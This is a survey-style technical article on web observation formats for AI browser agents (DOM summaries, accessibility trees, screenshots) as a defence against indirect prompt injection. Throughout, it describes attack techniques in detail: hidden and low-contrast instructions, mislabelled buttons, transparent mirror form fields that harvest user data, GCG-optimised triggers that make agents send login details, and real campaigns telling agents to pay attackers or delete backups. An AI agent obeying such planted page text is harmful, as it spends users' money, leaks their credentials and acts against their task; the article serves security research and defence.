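# Web observation formats for AI browser agents as a security boundary

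## How a browser agent observes a page, and who can shape what it sees

A browser agent is a program in which a large language model operates a web browser on someone's behalf. The user types a task, such as finding an invoice or booking a flight, and the agent tries to complete it by opening pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. OpenAI included one in its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, came out of beta in August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Both act inside the user's own browser, with the accounts the user is already logged into, so an email the agent sends goes out in the user's name.

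The model in a browser agent receives a web page only after software has converted it into text, an image or both, and it chooses its next action from the result. Everything about the current page that the software passes to the model at one step is called the observation. Developers tend to weigh formats by cost and reliability, as Vardanyan (2025) does in *Building Browser Agents* after a year of running a commercial agent. But the format also determines which of the page's contents reach the model, and strangers write much of what a web page contains. The security question is whether the choice of format can keep an attacker's content from steering the agent.

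### The loop

An agent works in a cycle. The software captures the page and builds an observation from it. The model receives the observation, the user's task and some record of earlier steps, and returns one action, such as clicking a particular button. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the software captures it again.

Researchers usually describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a decision-maker that never sees the full state of its surroundings. In the notation of *Read More, Think More* (2026), s is the state of the page and Ω is the observation function:

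o = Ω(s)

At step t, the model picks an action aₜ based on its instructions, the current observation oₜ, and the earlier observations and actions. The page then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, which includes scripts, off-screen elements, styling rules and the values in form fields. The model next receives the observation Ω(sₜ₊₁), which contains only part of that state.

The same notation describes an attack. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) holds the model, the task and the history fixed and changes only the page, from s to an altered s̃. The model then receives Ω(s̃) and may choose a different action. The attacker cannot touch the agent's software and does not know the user's task, so until the agent is deceived, the attacker can influence it only through Ω. Content that Ω drops cannot influence the model's choice, but it can still change what a click does, which is a separate danger.

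### Four formats

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made the observation format a setting that experimenters could change. It is a test environment of working websites (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system) that researchers run on their own machines. Every observation contains the page address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab. Experimenters can choose HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot for that content, and can limit any of these to the part of the page visible in the window.

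A site sends HTML markup, which the browser uses to build the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements, attributes and text. An agent may receive either the whole tree as text or a DOM summary that keeps only selected elements and attributes.

Browsers maintain a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers. Each entry has a role (button, link, text box), states such as "required", and an accessible name, which is a text label that may differ from the text on the screen. The tree leaves out most markup that exists only for layout, so it is far shorter than the DOM.

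A screenshot is the rendered page as pixels. A set-of-mark observation is a screenshot on which the agent's software has drawn numbered boxes around the elements the model can choose. WebArena (2023) did not list set-of-mark among its formats, but later environments such as *TimeWarp* (2026) do.

Real agents often mix these formats. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests both screenshot-only agents, which receive pixels and no page text, and hybrid agents, which also get an indexed list of the page's interactive elements with the role and label of each. Even an agent called a "screenshot agent" can use more than screenshots. In SeeAct, the agent that *MIRAGE* (2026) attacks, the model describes its next action from a screenshot, and a second model call then reads the page's HTML to find the matching element. An attacker may therefore target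 either the screenshot or the HTML.

The format also affects how the model identifies the element it wants to act on. In WebArena, an agent can give either screen coordinates or the element's ID number. With IDs, the model picks from a finite list and does not have to locate the element on the screen.

### Instructions from strangers

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect the agent from the user's task by placing instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a product review might include a sentence instructing any AI reader to change the account's email address. The attacker can do this without contacting the agent directly, since the agent loads the content itself.

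Prompt injection works because a language model receives the task, the page and the system's rules as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent. Training can make a model favour the user's words over a web page's, but this is a learned tendency that nothing enforces.

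A page can deceive an agent without an injection. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sets aside ordinary false content that would also fool a person or a conventional program. A dishonest review praising bad headphones is content of this kind, but a review telling the model to ignore the user's budget and buy a $2,000 pair is an injection. The distinction is harder to draw when the task requires reading reviews, because the agent is then supposed to let a stranger's words affect its choice. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Prismata*, a defence that filters pages before the agent reads them, and leave fake reviews to the shop's moderators.

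### Who writes the page

Attackers differ in how much of the page they control, and four cases cover most of the literature.

A site owner controls all of a page's markup, styling, scripts and accessibility labels, and can therefore make the visible page and the underlying text disagree. Guo and colleagues study a phishing version, in which the attacker clones a harmless page and adds a pop-up that makes logging in look necessary. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, treats a hacker who takes over a site as equivalent to its owner, since the hacker gains the same control.

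A user who can only post text has much less control over the page. Reviewers, commenters and forum members supply words, and a well-run site strips out any code. Their advantage is that the words appear on a legitimate site where the victim is logged in. Villa and colleagues call this "Cross-Site Prompting", after cross-site scripting, the older attack that plants code in a trusted page. Plain text can also reach an agent through several formats. Liu and colleagues list WASP, an attack through planted forum posts and code-hosting issues, as reaching the screenshot, the accessibility tree, the raw HTML and the text that accompanies numbered marks.

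An advertiser or seller may control a single image or slot. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which a seller alters a product photo so that the captioning model some agents use writes a caption containing the seller's instruction. The attack succeeded in up to 67% of cases. How much of the page an advertiser can influence depends on how the site embeds the advert. An advert inside a sandboxed frame stays in its slot. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that third-party material may also sit directly in the site's own document, and it therefore treats every element that a third party's script creates or modifies as untrusted.

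An attacker can also change the code of an honest owner's page, through a script-injection flaw in the site or a malicious browser extension. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported that extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that such access allows, in which the attacker waits until the agent has taken its screenshot, then changes where the "Place Order" button sends the form. The page looks exactly the same after the change, and the agent reports that it placed the order. Every observation format is exposed to this in principle, because the agent's observation is always slightly out of date when it clicks.

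Most proposed defences cover only attacks by people who post content or place ads on a site. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) assumes the website's operator is fully trustworthy. Villa and colleagues exclude attackers who can run scripts on the trusted site. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also assume an honest owner in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They argue that a malicious site can do harm just by loading, and that half of internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by organisations with reputations to protect. Their assumption is reasonable for a large shop but not for a cloned login page, and they suggest an allow-list of trusted sites, with weaker defences everywhere else.

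### Three questions for a format

The attackers exploit different properties of Ω, so it helps to put the same questions to each format.

An observation format may let hidden or private content through to the model. Hidden content is page content that the model receives but a person looking at the page cannot see, so an attacker can use it to reach the model without the user noticing. Private content, such as a saved address or an account balance, can leak because once it enters the observation, the model can repeat it somewhere else.

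The browser measures some parts of an observation, such as where a box sits on the screen. Other parts, such as an accessible name, are whatever the page's developer wrote, so the developer can fake them.

An observation can omit information the agent needs to judge an action. Villa and colleagues give the example of a click on a numbered element, which might complete a purchase, reply to an attacker's review or open an advert. The command looks the same each time. If the observation omits the surrounding structure, or the fact that a panel came from another company, the model cannot tell these actions apart, however well it reasons.

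### Rates and boundaries

The experiments repeatedly use two measurements. Benign task success is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. WebArena measures this by checking the outcome, for instance whether an order exists in the site's database. In 2023, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

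Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies define success differently and include different runs in the denominator. Villa and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent interacts with the planted content, even with a single click. Guo and colleagues apply a much stricter test, requiring the agent to enter the user's sensitive information on the attacker's page, and still report an average success rate of 86%. Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encounters, which excludes runs where the agent never opened the poisoned page.

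The rate also depends on who wrote the attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against its newer models on the company's original test, even without extra safeguards. The company has since retired that test. On a harder one, with attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to break the system), 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the latter result as zero across 129 scenarios. This is real progress, but even if each scenario were an independent trial, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate also assumes future attacks resemble the tested ones, whereas a determined attacker can use adaptive attacks, revised with knowledge of the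 defence, to look for cases the test missed.

In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data at different levels of trust, and it commits to fixing violations. It classes features that make attacks harder but have known gaps as defence in depth, and by default it does not fix ways around them. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore not enough to make a defence a security boundary. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes the browser's same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (the combination of scheme, host and port in its address) from reading pages from another, even if the page is hostile. However, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* finds that in the least restrictive of the seven browsers it examined, a malicious site that manages a prompt injection can use the agent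 to get around the policy.

Suppose two versions of a page, s and s′, differ only in what the attacker wrote. The strictest boundary for an observation format requires Ω(s) = Ω(s′) for every such pair, so that nothing the attacker writes can change what the model receives. A looser boundary lets the observations differ, but uses ordinary code outside the model to restrict the agent to a set of actions that the attacker's content cannot enlarge. Either property must hold whatever the page contains. Nikolić and colleagues aim for the strict version by masking untrusted regions of the page, and their guarantee depends on someone having labelled those regions correctly. They also assume that any attacker-controlled content in the model's input gives the attacker full control of its output. Under that assumption, a format that passes a review written by a stranger to the model in any form is not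 a boundary by itself.

A blank observation would satisfy the strict property, but the agent could do nothing with it. Every security result therefore has to be reported with the agent's success rate on benign tasks.

### An example page

One invented page makes the formats easier to compare. A user has started to order a desk lamp from an online shop and then had second thoughts. The agent's task is to read the reviews and cancel the order if buyers report that the lamp flickers. The page contains, among other things:

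(a) a review by a stranger, in plain text under the product description;

(b) a paragraph that the page's styling hides, so that it is present in the HTML but a person sees nothing there;

(c) a button that reads "Cancel" on the screen and has the accessible name "Confirm order";

(d) a photo of the lamp, which the seller uploaded;

(e) a card number field, which the browser has filled in from the user's saved details.

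The reviewer controls only the words of (a), and the seller controls only the picture in (d). A dishonest site owner or someone who has tampered with the code could have added the hidden paragraph and the mislabelled button, but both could also be innocent. Honest sites often hide text, for example in collapsed menus, and a developer who copies a button and forgets to change its label produces (c). The card number doesn't come from an attacker, and the user wants it to stay on the page.

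## HTML and DOM summaries

An agent that reads a page as text receives some version of the page's HTML. The full HTML of a commercial site is long and mostly useless to the model, so developers shorten it. The method they use determines which text from third parties reaches the model.

### From markup to text

A typical agent prepares the text in six steps:

1. The browser parses the site's HTML into the DOM.
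2. It runs the page's scripts, which can add, change or delete elements.
3. The agent's software copies the DOM and drops the scripts and style sheets, which take up a lot of space.
4. It selects the elements and attributes to keep. Text, buttons, links and form fields usually stay, and containers that exist only for layout usually go.
5. It numbers the elements the model can act on.
6. It serialises the result, which means writing the tree out as one string of text.

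Some agents skip the browser and work from the server's reply to a fetch tool's request. No scripts run, so any content they would have added is missing, and there is no rendered page to check the text against. An agent that reads the live DOM is better placed to check, because its software can query the browser for an element's size and colour and whether something covers it. The software has to make these queries, because copying the DOM out as text doesn't provide this information.

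Some shortening is hard to avoid. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) collected 52 page states from real websites and found that the full HTML of 42% of them exceeded GPT-4o's input limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Their program, D2Snap, flattens the DOM tree by replacing containers with their contents, discards kinds of attribute that score below a relevance threshold, and drops the least central sentences from each block of text. It always keeps buttons, links and form fields. In the main configuration, which aims to remove 90% of the tree's height, every page fit, and the average page used 16.5% of the limit.

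None of these rules depends on who wrote the text or whether a person can see it. D2Snap keeps at least one sentence from every block, so an attacker's sentence survives if it stands alone in its element. D2Snap also keeps form fields, including planted ones. Flattening can also destroy evidence that content was hidden, because replacing a container with its contents removes the container's `hidden` attribute. Schiepanski and Piël accept that attributes can get lost this way, and suggest removing hidden parts of the page beforehand.

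### The lamp page as a DOM summary

A DOM summary of the desk lamp page might look like this, with square brackets around the words that stand in for longer content:

```
<h1>Desk lamp</h1>
<img alt="Black desk lamp">
<p>Mine started to flicker after a week.</p>
<p>[full text of the hidden paragraph]</p>
#1 <input name="card-number" value="[saved number]">
#2 <button aria-label="Confirm order">Cancel</button>
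```

The review and the hidden paragraph look alike. In the original page, a style sheet rule hid all elements of the paragraph's class. Step 3 removed the style sheet, which contained the only sign that the paragraph was hidden.

The summary represents the button better because it includes both the visible word "Cancel" and the accessible name "Confirm order", so the model could detect the conflict. If the developer had left `aria-label` off the list of attributes to keep, the model would receive only "Cancel".

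The summary represents the seller's photo only by its alternative text, a short description that the site supplies for people who can't see the picture. An instruction hidden in the photo's pixels would not reach a model that reads only this summary. The card number appears only if the software reads the field's current value, because the `value` attribute in the HTML normally holds what the field contained when the page loaded.

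### Where text can hide

Text extractors, which reduce HTML to plain text, are especially prone to passing on hidden content. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) demonstrated this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers, one in a visible note and five hidden. The model received the visible note and three of the hidden instructions: a block that the styling removed from the display, white text on a white background, and the text of a one-pixel element. It did not receive the other two, which were in an HTML comment and the alternative text of an image.

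According to Saxton, an extractor collects the text between a page's tags without applying the styling. It therefore includes text that the styling hides. It leaves out comments, which don't count as text between tags, and alternative text, which sits inside the image's tag. In all three of Saxton's setups the model answered the question about bins correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. The test covered one page and one person's system, so it is better evidence about extraction than about how models behave.

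Other conversions keep different things:

| Hiding place | Plain text from HTML | Typical DOM summary | Full HTML | Full server response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that styling removes | Yes | Yes, unless the software checks | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny or background-coloured text | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Comments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative text | Usually not | Usually | Yes | Yes |
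| Other attributes | No | Selected ones | Yes | Yes |
| HTTP headers | No | No | No | Yes |

Text hidden with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` is the easiest hidden text to filter if the agent has a live browser, because the browser's `innerText` property leaves it out. But `innerText` still returns text that is in a one-pixel font or positioned far off the screen, so a developer who relies on it to get only visible text will let some hidden content through.

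Text coloured like its background is harder to detect because the software has to compare the text's colour with whatever lies behind it, which may be a photograph or another element. `innerText` returns this text too.

HTML comments are notes that programmers leave in the markup, and browsers never display them. They stay in the DOM, but a summary made by selecting elements leaves them out because a comment isn't an element. An agent that receives the full HTML gets all the comments.

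Alternative text and other attributes are harder to handle because they are often useful. When a search button shows only a magnifying glass, its `aria-label` is the only text that identifies it. A developer who drops every such attribute will leave the agent with buttons it can't tell apart, but keeping them lets whoever writes the markup add words that never appear on the screen. Extractors that convert pages to Markdown, a simple text format with its own notation for images, often keep the alternative text that Saxton's extractors lost.

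HTTP headers are metadata that a server sends before the page. They aren't part of the DOM, so an agent that reads only the DOM doesn't receive them, but a fetch tool may pass them to the model along with the page.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often websites use these hiding places. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (individual server names). They looked for 3,963 phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They counted all matches in HTTP headers as genuine without reviewing them in the same way.

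The Common Crawl search found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. These pages were on only 285 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Because they searched those two services specifically for the phrases, only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

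About half of the full set, 7,887 injections, were in HTTP headers, with 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 1,996 in structured data (machine-readable descriptions meant mainly for search engines), 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata such as titles. Browsers don't display headers, comments or structured data on the page, and Khodayari and colleagues classed everything outside the ordinary elements, 70% of the total, as invisible by nature. Most of that 70% would never reach an agent that works from a typical DOM summary, so the injections in page elements matter more for browser agents.

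To test whether people could see those, the researchers opened the pages in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, found the matching text and inspected its element. By then 1,583 of the injections had disappeared and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 were hidden by the study's criteria. Many used several techniques at once, so the counts overlap:

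| Technique | Injections |
|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 |
| Another element covers the text | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Font of one pixel or less | 1,358 |
| Element one pixel wide or high, or smaller | 851 |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 |
| Clipping or masking | 108 |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 |
| Zero opacity | 20 |
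| Large negative offset from the page | 20 |

Some of these criteria are generous, so the true share of hidden injections is probably somewhat lower than 92%. The contrast test counts text as hidden below a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the accessibility guidelines' minimum for comfortable reading, but plenty of pale grey text below that ratio is still legible. The window test may also count text that a person could reach by scrolling. The ranking is still useful to anyone building a filter, because it shows that `display:none`, which `innerText` leaves out, accounts for only 281 cases, while low-contrast text, which `innerText` keeps, accounts for the most cases.

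The instructions were aimed mainly at crawlers and scrapers, and most had little to do with hijacking someone's browser. The largest group, 8,469, were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Another 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots by having them include a particular word or contact a particular address. There were 1,521 that promoted a product, a website or a person, sometimes by demanding a positive review. Only 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and 13 were meant to obtain secrets or the system's own instructions. An injection could fall into more than one group.

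Much of the volume comes from copying, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%, although defences for browser agents often focus on attackers who post such content. This split may partly reflect Common Crawl's coverage, which includes little from behind logins or from social media feeds, where an attacker would reach more people's agents. A phrase search also misses instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, so Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

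The high count for headers also calls for caution because nobody sorted the matches by hand. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned 217 million server responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 collection, for the security company Signals Corps. Headers aimed at AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but 7,271 of those sites sent pointers, such as the address of a file describing the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and the attempts from 22 of them were pranks.

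Andrews also tested whether headers could influence an agent. Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, encountered test headers during routine tasks such as checking whether a site was up. The models did not follow the headers' instructions by default, but when the user had asked them to do what the site said, they followed them in seven of nine runs. In those seven runs, the models applied the user's permission to text the user couldn't see.

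Criminals use the same hiding places. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake documentation page for a Python library to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The attackers moved text off the screen with styling or placed it in structured data. Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, and four made the payment. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* reports that another security company, Forcepoint, found instructions to delete backups, send $5,000 through PayPal and reveal a secret key. Such attacks are still rare but may be becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

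### Form fields only the agent can see

A phrase search would probably miss the Environmental Injection Attack, because its text reads like ordinary help on a form. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *EIA* to collect what a user meant for a real form field. The attacker adds a fully transparent field near the real one. In a version called mirror injection, the new field copies the real one's markup and adds an `aria-label` stating that this is the right place to enter, say, the recipient's name. If the agent types there, a script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, then sends the text to the attacker and deletes the field. The agent carries on with the task, and the user sees nothing unusual.

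The attack works because SeeAct, the agent that Liao and colleagues tested, decides on an action from the screenshot and only then looks for the element in the HTML. In simplified notation:

description = π₁(i, T, A)

action = π₂(i, h*, description, T, A)

Here i is the screenshot, T the user's task, A the earlier actions and h* the HTML after the attacker has changed it. The transparent field barely changes the screenshot, so the model correctly decides to enter the recipient's name. The attack takes effect only in the second step, where the model must choose between two nearly identical fields.

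The test set had 177 steps that involved personal information, on saved copies of real websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the planted field and typed text that almost exactly matched the user's data. With GPT-4V, one of the strongest models then available, mirror injection worked best when the copy was just above the real field, succeeding in 70% of steps. The rate fell to 25% just below the real field and 4% at the bottom of the page, and averaged 38% across all positions. Warnings in the agent's instructions made almost no difference, and VirusTotal, a standard malware scanner, flagged none of the pages.

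It is less clear how much the attacker gains. Liao and colleagues assume a malicious developer, or an honest one who has unknowingly used a contaminated code library. Either way, the attacker can run scripts on the page, and a script can record what the agent types into the real field. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the new danger is leaking the user's whole request, which might reveal a travel plan along with an email address. A normal form never receives that request, so an ordinary script couldn't steal it.

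The transparent version never achieved this second goal of stealing the whole request. The model selects what to type in the first step, from a screenshot that looks normal, so it never selected the whole request. Liao and colleagues then raised the planted text's opacity from 0 to 0.2, which made it faintly visible in the screenshot. The success rate rose to 16% at best with GPT-4V and stayed at zero with the two other models.

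Liao and colleagues warn that a countermeasure that drops every transparent element before the model reads the page would remove controls the agent needs, because legitimate sites often start elements at zero opacity and fade them in.

These experiments date from 2024, and models have since become much better at recognising planted instructions. Anthropic's 2025 tests of its Chrome agent, which Andrews cites, found attack success rates of 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them, and the company's 2026 results are far lower. But resistance to open commands may not help much against a false field label, because following the label looks like a plausible way to carry out the task rather than a departure from it. LoginTrap's high success rate in 2026 came from a similar approach, in which a pop-up makes logging in look like part of the task.

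## Accessibility trees and other descriptions written by the page

Liao and colleagues planted a fake form field with an `aria-label` describing it as the right place to type. A model reading the HTML can weigh that label against the rest of the markup, but in an accessibility tree the label becomes the field's name, and the model may have little else to identify the field by.

Many agents use the tree anyway because it is short and contains the elements a user can operate. In an example from Vardanyan, the HTML for one form field, a text box for "Total Weight (kg)", ran to more than 100 lines, mostly nested containers. The tree represented the field in two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number that the model could use in a command.

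### How a browser builds the tree

In Chrome, Blink builds the tree from the page it renders, according to *Blink Accessibility* in the documentation for Chromium, Chrome's open-source base. Most entries draw on both a DOM node and a layout object, which records how the browser has arranged that node on the page. Blink needs the layout because some elements are included only if they meet certain visibility and geometry conditions. Agent software requests the finished tree from the browser and writes it out as text.

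Blink drops many DOM nodes when it builds the accessibility tree. *Draft re-write of Section 5.1*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), excludes two kinds of elements: those that HTML marks as not displayed, and those with the role "presentation", which developers give to containers that exist only for layout. But W3C's standards contain no complete list of what to leave out. WICG, a group where browser developers draft proposals, reports that browsers are inconsistent as a result. Test results showing what reaches the model in one browser may therefore not hold in another.

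Each remaining element gets a role and, where they apply, states, a name and a description:

| Part | Example | Where the browser gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | button | The HTML tag, or a `role` attribute that overrides it |
| State | checked | The control itself, or an attribute such as `aria-checked` |
| Name | "Save" | The first usable source in the W3C's order |
| Description | "This is a required question" | Text that `aria-describedby` points to, then `aria-description`, then other sources such as a tooltip |

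The attributes that begin with `aria-` belong to ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a standard for describing elements that HTML can't describe by itself. Suppose a developer makes a checkbox out of a plain container and a drawing of a tick. The browser can't identify this as a checkbox, so the developer adds a role and an `aria-checked` attribute. The browser tracks whether an ordinary HTML checkbox is ticked, but for the home-made one it copies the attribute into the tree, even if the drawing shows the opposite.

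### Where an accessible name comes from

An element has only one accessible name, but several pieces of text may compete to supply it. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, gives the example of a text box that could take its name from a label, a title, placeholder text or any of several ARIA attributes. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, sets the order. Leaving out some special cases, the browser goes down this list and stops at the first source that supplies text:

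1. `aria-labelledby`, which points to other elements whose text becomes the name.
2. `aria-label`, which contains the name itself.
3. HTML's own labels, such as `<label>` for a form field or `alt` for an image.
4. The text inside the element, if its role allows this, as a button's does.
5. A tooltip, usually from the `title` attribute.

This order lets some unexpected text into the tree. An element's text includes any words a style sheet adds before or after it, which a program that extracts text from HTML would miss. Hidden text can also enter the tree through `aria-labelledby`. The browser normally ignores hidden elements when it computes names, but if `aria-labelledby` points directly to one, the W3C requires the browser to use all the text inside it. A paragraph hidden with `display:none` can therefore become the name of a visible button.

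The W3C's stated aim is to present accessible names "in a manner consistent with author intent". That works well for screen readers when the developer is honest. But the browser never compares the name with the words on the screen, so a developer can mislead an agent by using the procedure exactly as the W3C designed it.

### The lamp page as a tree

Written out as text, the tree for the desk lamp page might look like this:

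```
heading "Desk lamp" level=1
image "Black desk lamp"
text "Mine started to flicker after a week."
#1 textbox "" value="[saved number]"
#2 button "Confirm order"
```

To name the button, the browser looks for `aria-labelledby` and finds none. It then finds an `aria-label` containing "Confirm order" and uses that as the name. It stops there, two steps before it would have read the text inside the button, which is "Cancel". Some agents also print the text inside a control as a separate entry, which would give the model both "Confirm order" and "Cancel". A format with one line per control would leave out "Cancel".

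The user wanted to cancel the order if buyers reported flickering, and one buyer has. The model now looks for a way to cancel and can't find one. It would be worse if the button that places the order had the accessible name "Cancel". The agent could then buy the lamp while trying to follow the user's instruction, and its own record would show a click on "Cancel".

The accessibility guidelines prohibit this kind of mismatch by requiring an element's accessible name to contain its visible text, partly so that people who control a computer by voice can say the words they see. WebAIM notes that the rule doesn't apply to a button showing only an arrow, since the button has no text to match. An agent that receives only the accessibility tree can't check names against the pixels, as software that also has a screenshot can.

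The card field no longer has a label. The DOM summary included the attribute `name="card-number"`, but the browser uses that attribute to submit the form, not to determine the accessible name. The tree still includes the field's value, so the model receives the card number without a label. The hidden paragraph is also missing, assuming the style sheet hid it with `display:none`. Some other ways of hiding it would have left it in the tree.

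### Which hidden content remains

The W3C's definition of "hidden" is narrower than "a person can't see it":

| Content | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | No, unless a label points to it |
| `aria-hidden="true"` | No, unless a label points to it |
| Zero opacity | Yes |
| Positioned off the screen | Yes |
| Behind another element | Yes |
| Tiny or background-coloured text | Usually |
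| Alternative text of an image | Usually |
| HTML comments | No |

This makes the tree a weak filter for hidden instructions. Most of the hidden injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements used low contrast, which has no effect on the tree. The transparent field in Liao and colleagues' attack would also remain in the tree, with the attacker's label as its name.

Browsers keep off-screen text in the accessibility tree because many sites include text meant only for screen readers, such as a "skip to main content" link or the word "Price" before a number, and use styling to keep it out of sight. An attacker can hide an instruction with the same styling. If an agent's software discarded everything off the screen, it would lose these labels and any content the user could reach by scrolling.

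Elements behind a dialog can cause mistakes even without an attacker. A careful developer hides the rest of the page from the accessibility tree while a dialog is open, but on other sites the background buttons stay in the tree. Vardanyan warns that an agent may then click one of them because the tree doesn't show which element is on top.

The `aria-hidden` attribute causes the opposite problem, since it can remove visible content from the tree. Developers use it for decorative icons and repeated text, and WebAIM (2025) found an average of 18 uses per home page. A dishonest shop could put it on the line saying a free trial renews at full price. The user would see the warning, but an agent reading the tree would miss it and might sign up.

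### What the tree loses

Some applications draw their interface on an HTML canvas, a single element that a script fills with pixels. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as sites that mainly do this. The drawn objects have no DOM elements, so an agent may receive an entry for the canvas but none for the shapes or cells in it.

The tree also loses most of the page's layout. Kwon and Lee (2026) point out in *Region4Web* that its hierarchy follows the nesting of the markup, which may not match how the page's parts work together. Some sites put a field's help text at the end of the document without linking it to the field. A person sees the text beside the field, but the model may read it hundreds of entries later. The tree also doesn't record who wrote each entry, so a stranger's review and the shop's returns policy can both appear as plain text.

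Missing labels are common. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected accessibility errors per page across the top million home pages in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that a third of form inputs had no proper label and that 51% of pages had at least one such input. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that 30.6% of pages had an empty button, meaning one with no text to name it.

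Developers are adding more ARIA without fixing this. The average home page in 2026 had over 133 ARIA attributes, more than six times as many as in 2019. Pages with ARIA had more errors than pages without it, but WebAIM cautioned in its 2025 edition that ARIA may not cause the errors, since the pages that use it are more complex.

These figures probably understate the problem for agents. Six categories account for 96% of the errors, and none of them covers a label that contradicts the visible text. The lamp page's "Cancel" button would pass because it has a name. The survey also covers only home pages, but agents do much of their riskier work in checkouts and account settings.

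### Strings optimised to control the agent

An attacker can also use the tree to deliver text that is meaningless to people. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-based Autonomous Web Navigation*, searched for strings, called triggers, that would make an agent take a chosen action regardless of the user's request. Their agent used BrowserGym, an open-source framework that puts the accessibility tree into the model's prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

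They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that other researchers introduced in 2023 to get past models' safety training. Suppose the attacker wants the action y, and the trigger t sits between the earlier part of the prompt, aᵢ, and the later part, bᵢ. Each i is a different user goal. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(y | aᵢ ‖ t ‖ bᵢ)

where p is the probability the model gives to y, and ‖ joins pieces of text. Minimising this sum makes the attacker's action likely across all the goals at once. GCG uses the model's gradients (measures of how its output responds to small changes) to estimate which replacement tokens would help. It tests some of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. With a reduced number of candidates per round, finding a trigger for a single goal took under three hours on average, and often less than one if the starting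 string already contained the target action.

Johnson and colleagues chose a different action for each of five real sites:

| Site | Action the trigger was meant to cause |
|---|---|
| Chess.com | Refuse the task, with a message about cheating |
| A binary numbers game | Click a link to a blog |
| City Brew Tours | Click a banner advert |
| Norway's UN mission | Click the link to its Twitter page |
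| Google Translate | Close the tab |

They optimised each trigger on 25 user goals and tested it on 200. The lowest attack success rate was 83%, on City Brew Tours.

A harder test used one trigger across many sites to make the agent send the user's login details to an attacker. The researchers optimised the trigger on copies of eight login pages, and the agent sent both the username and password on seven of them. On 11 other login pages, it sent at least one of the two on six (55%), including both on three.

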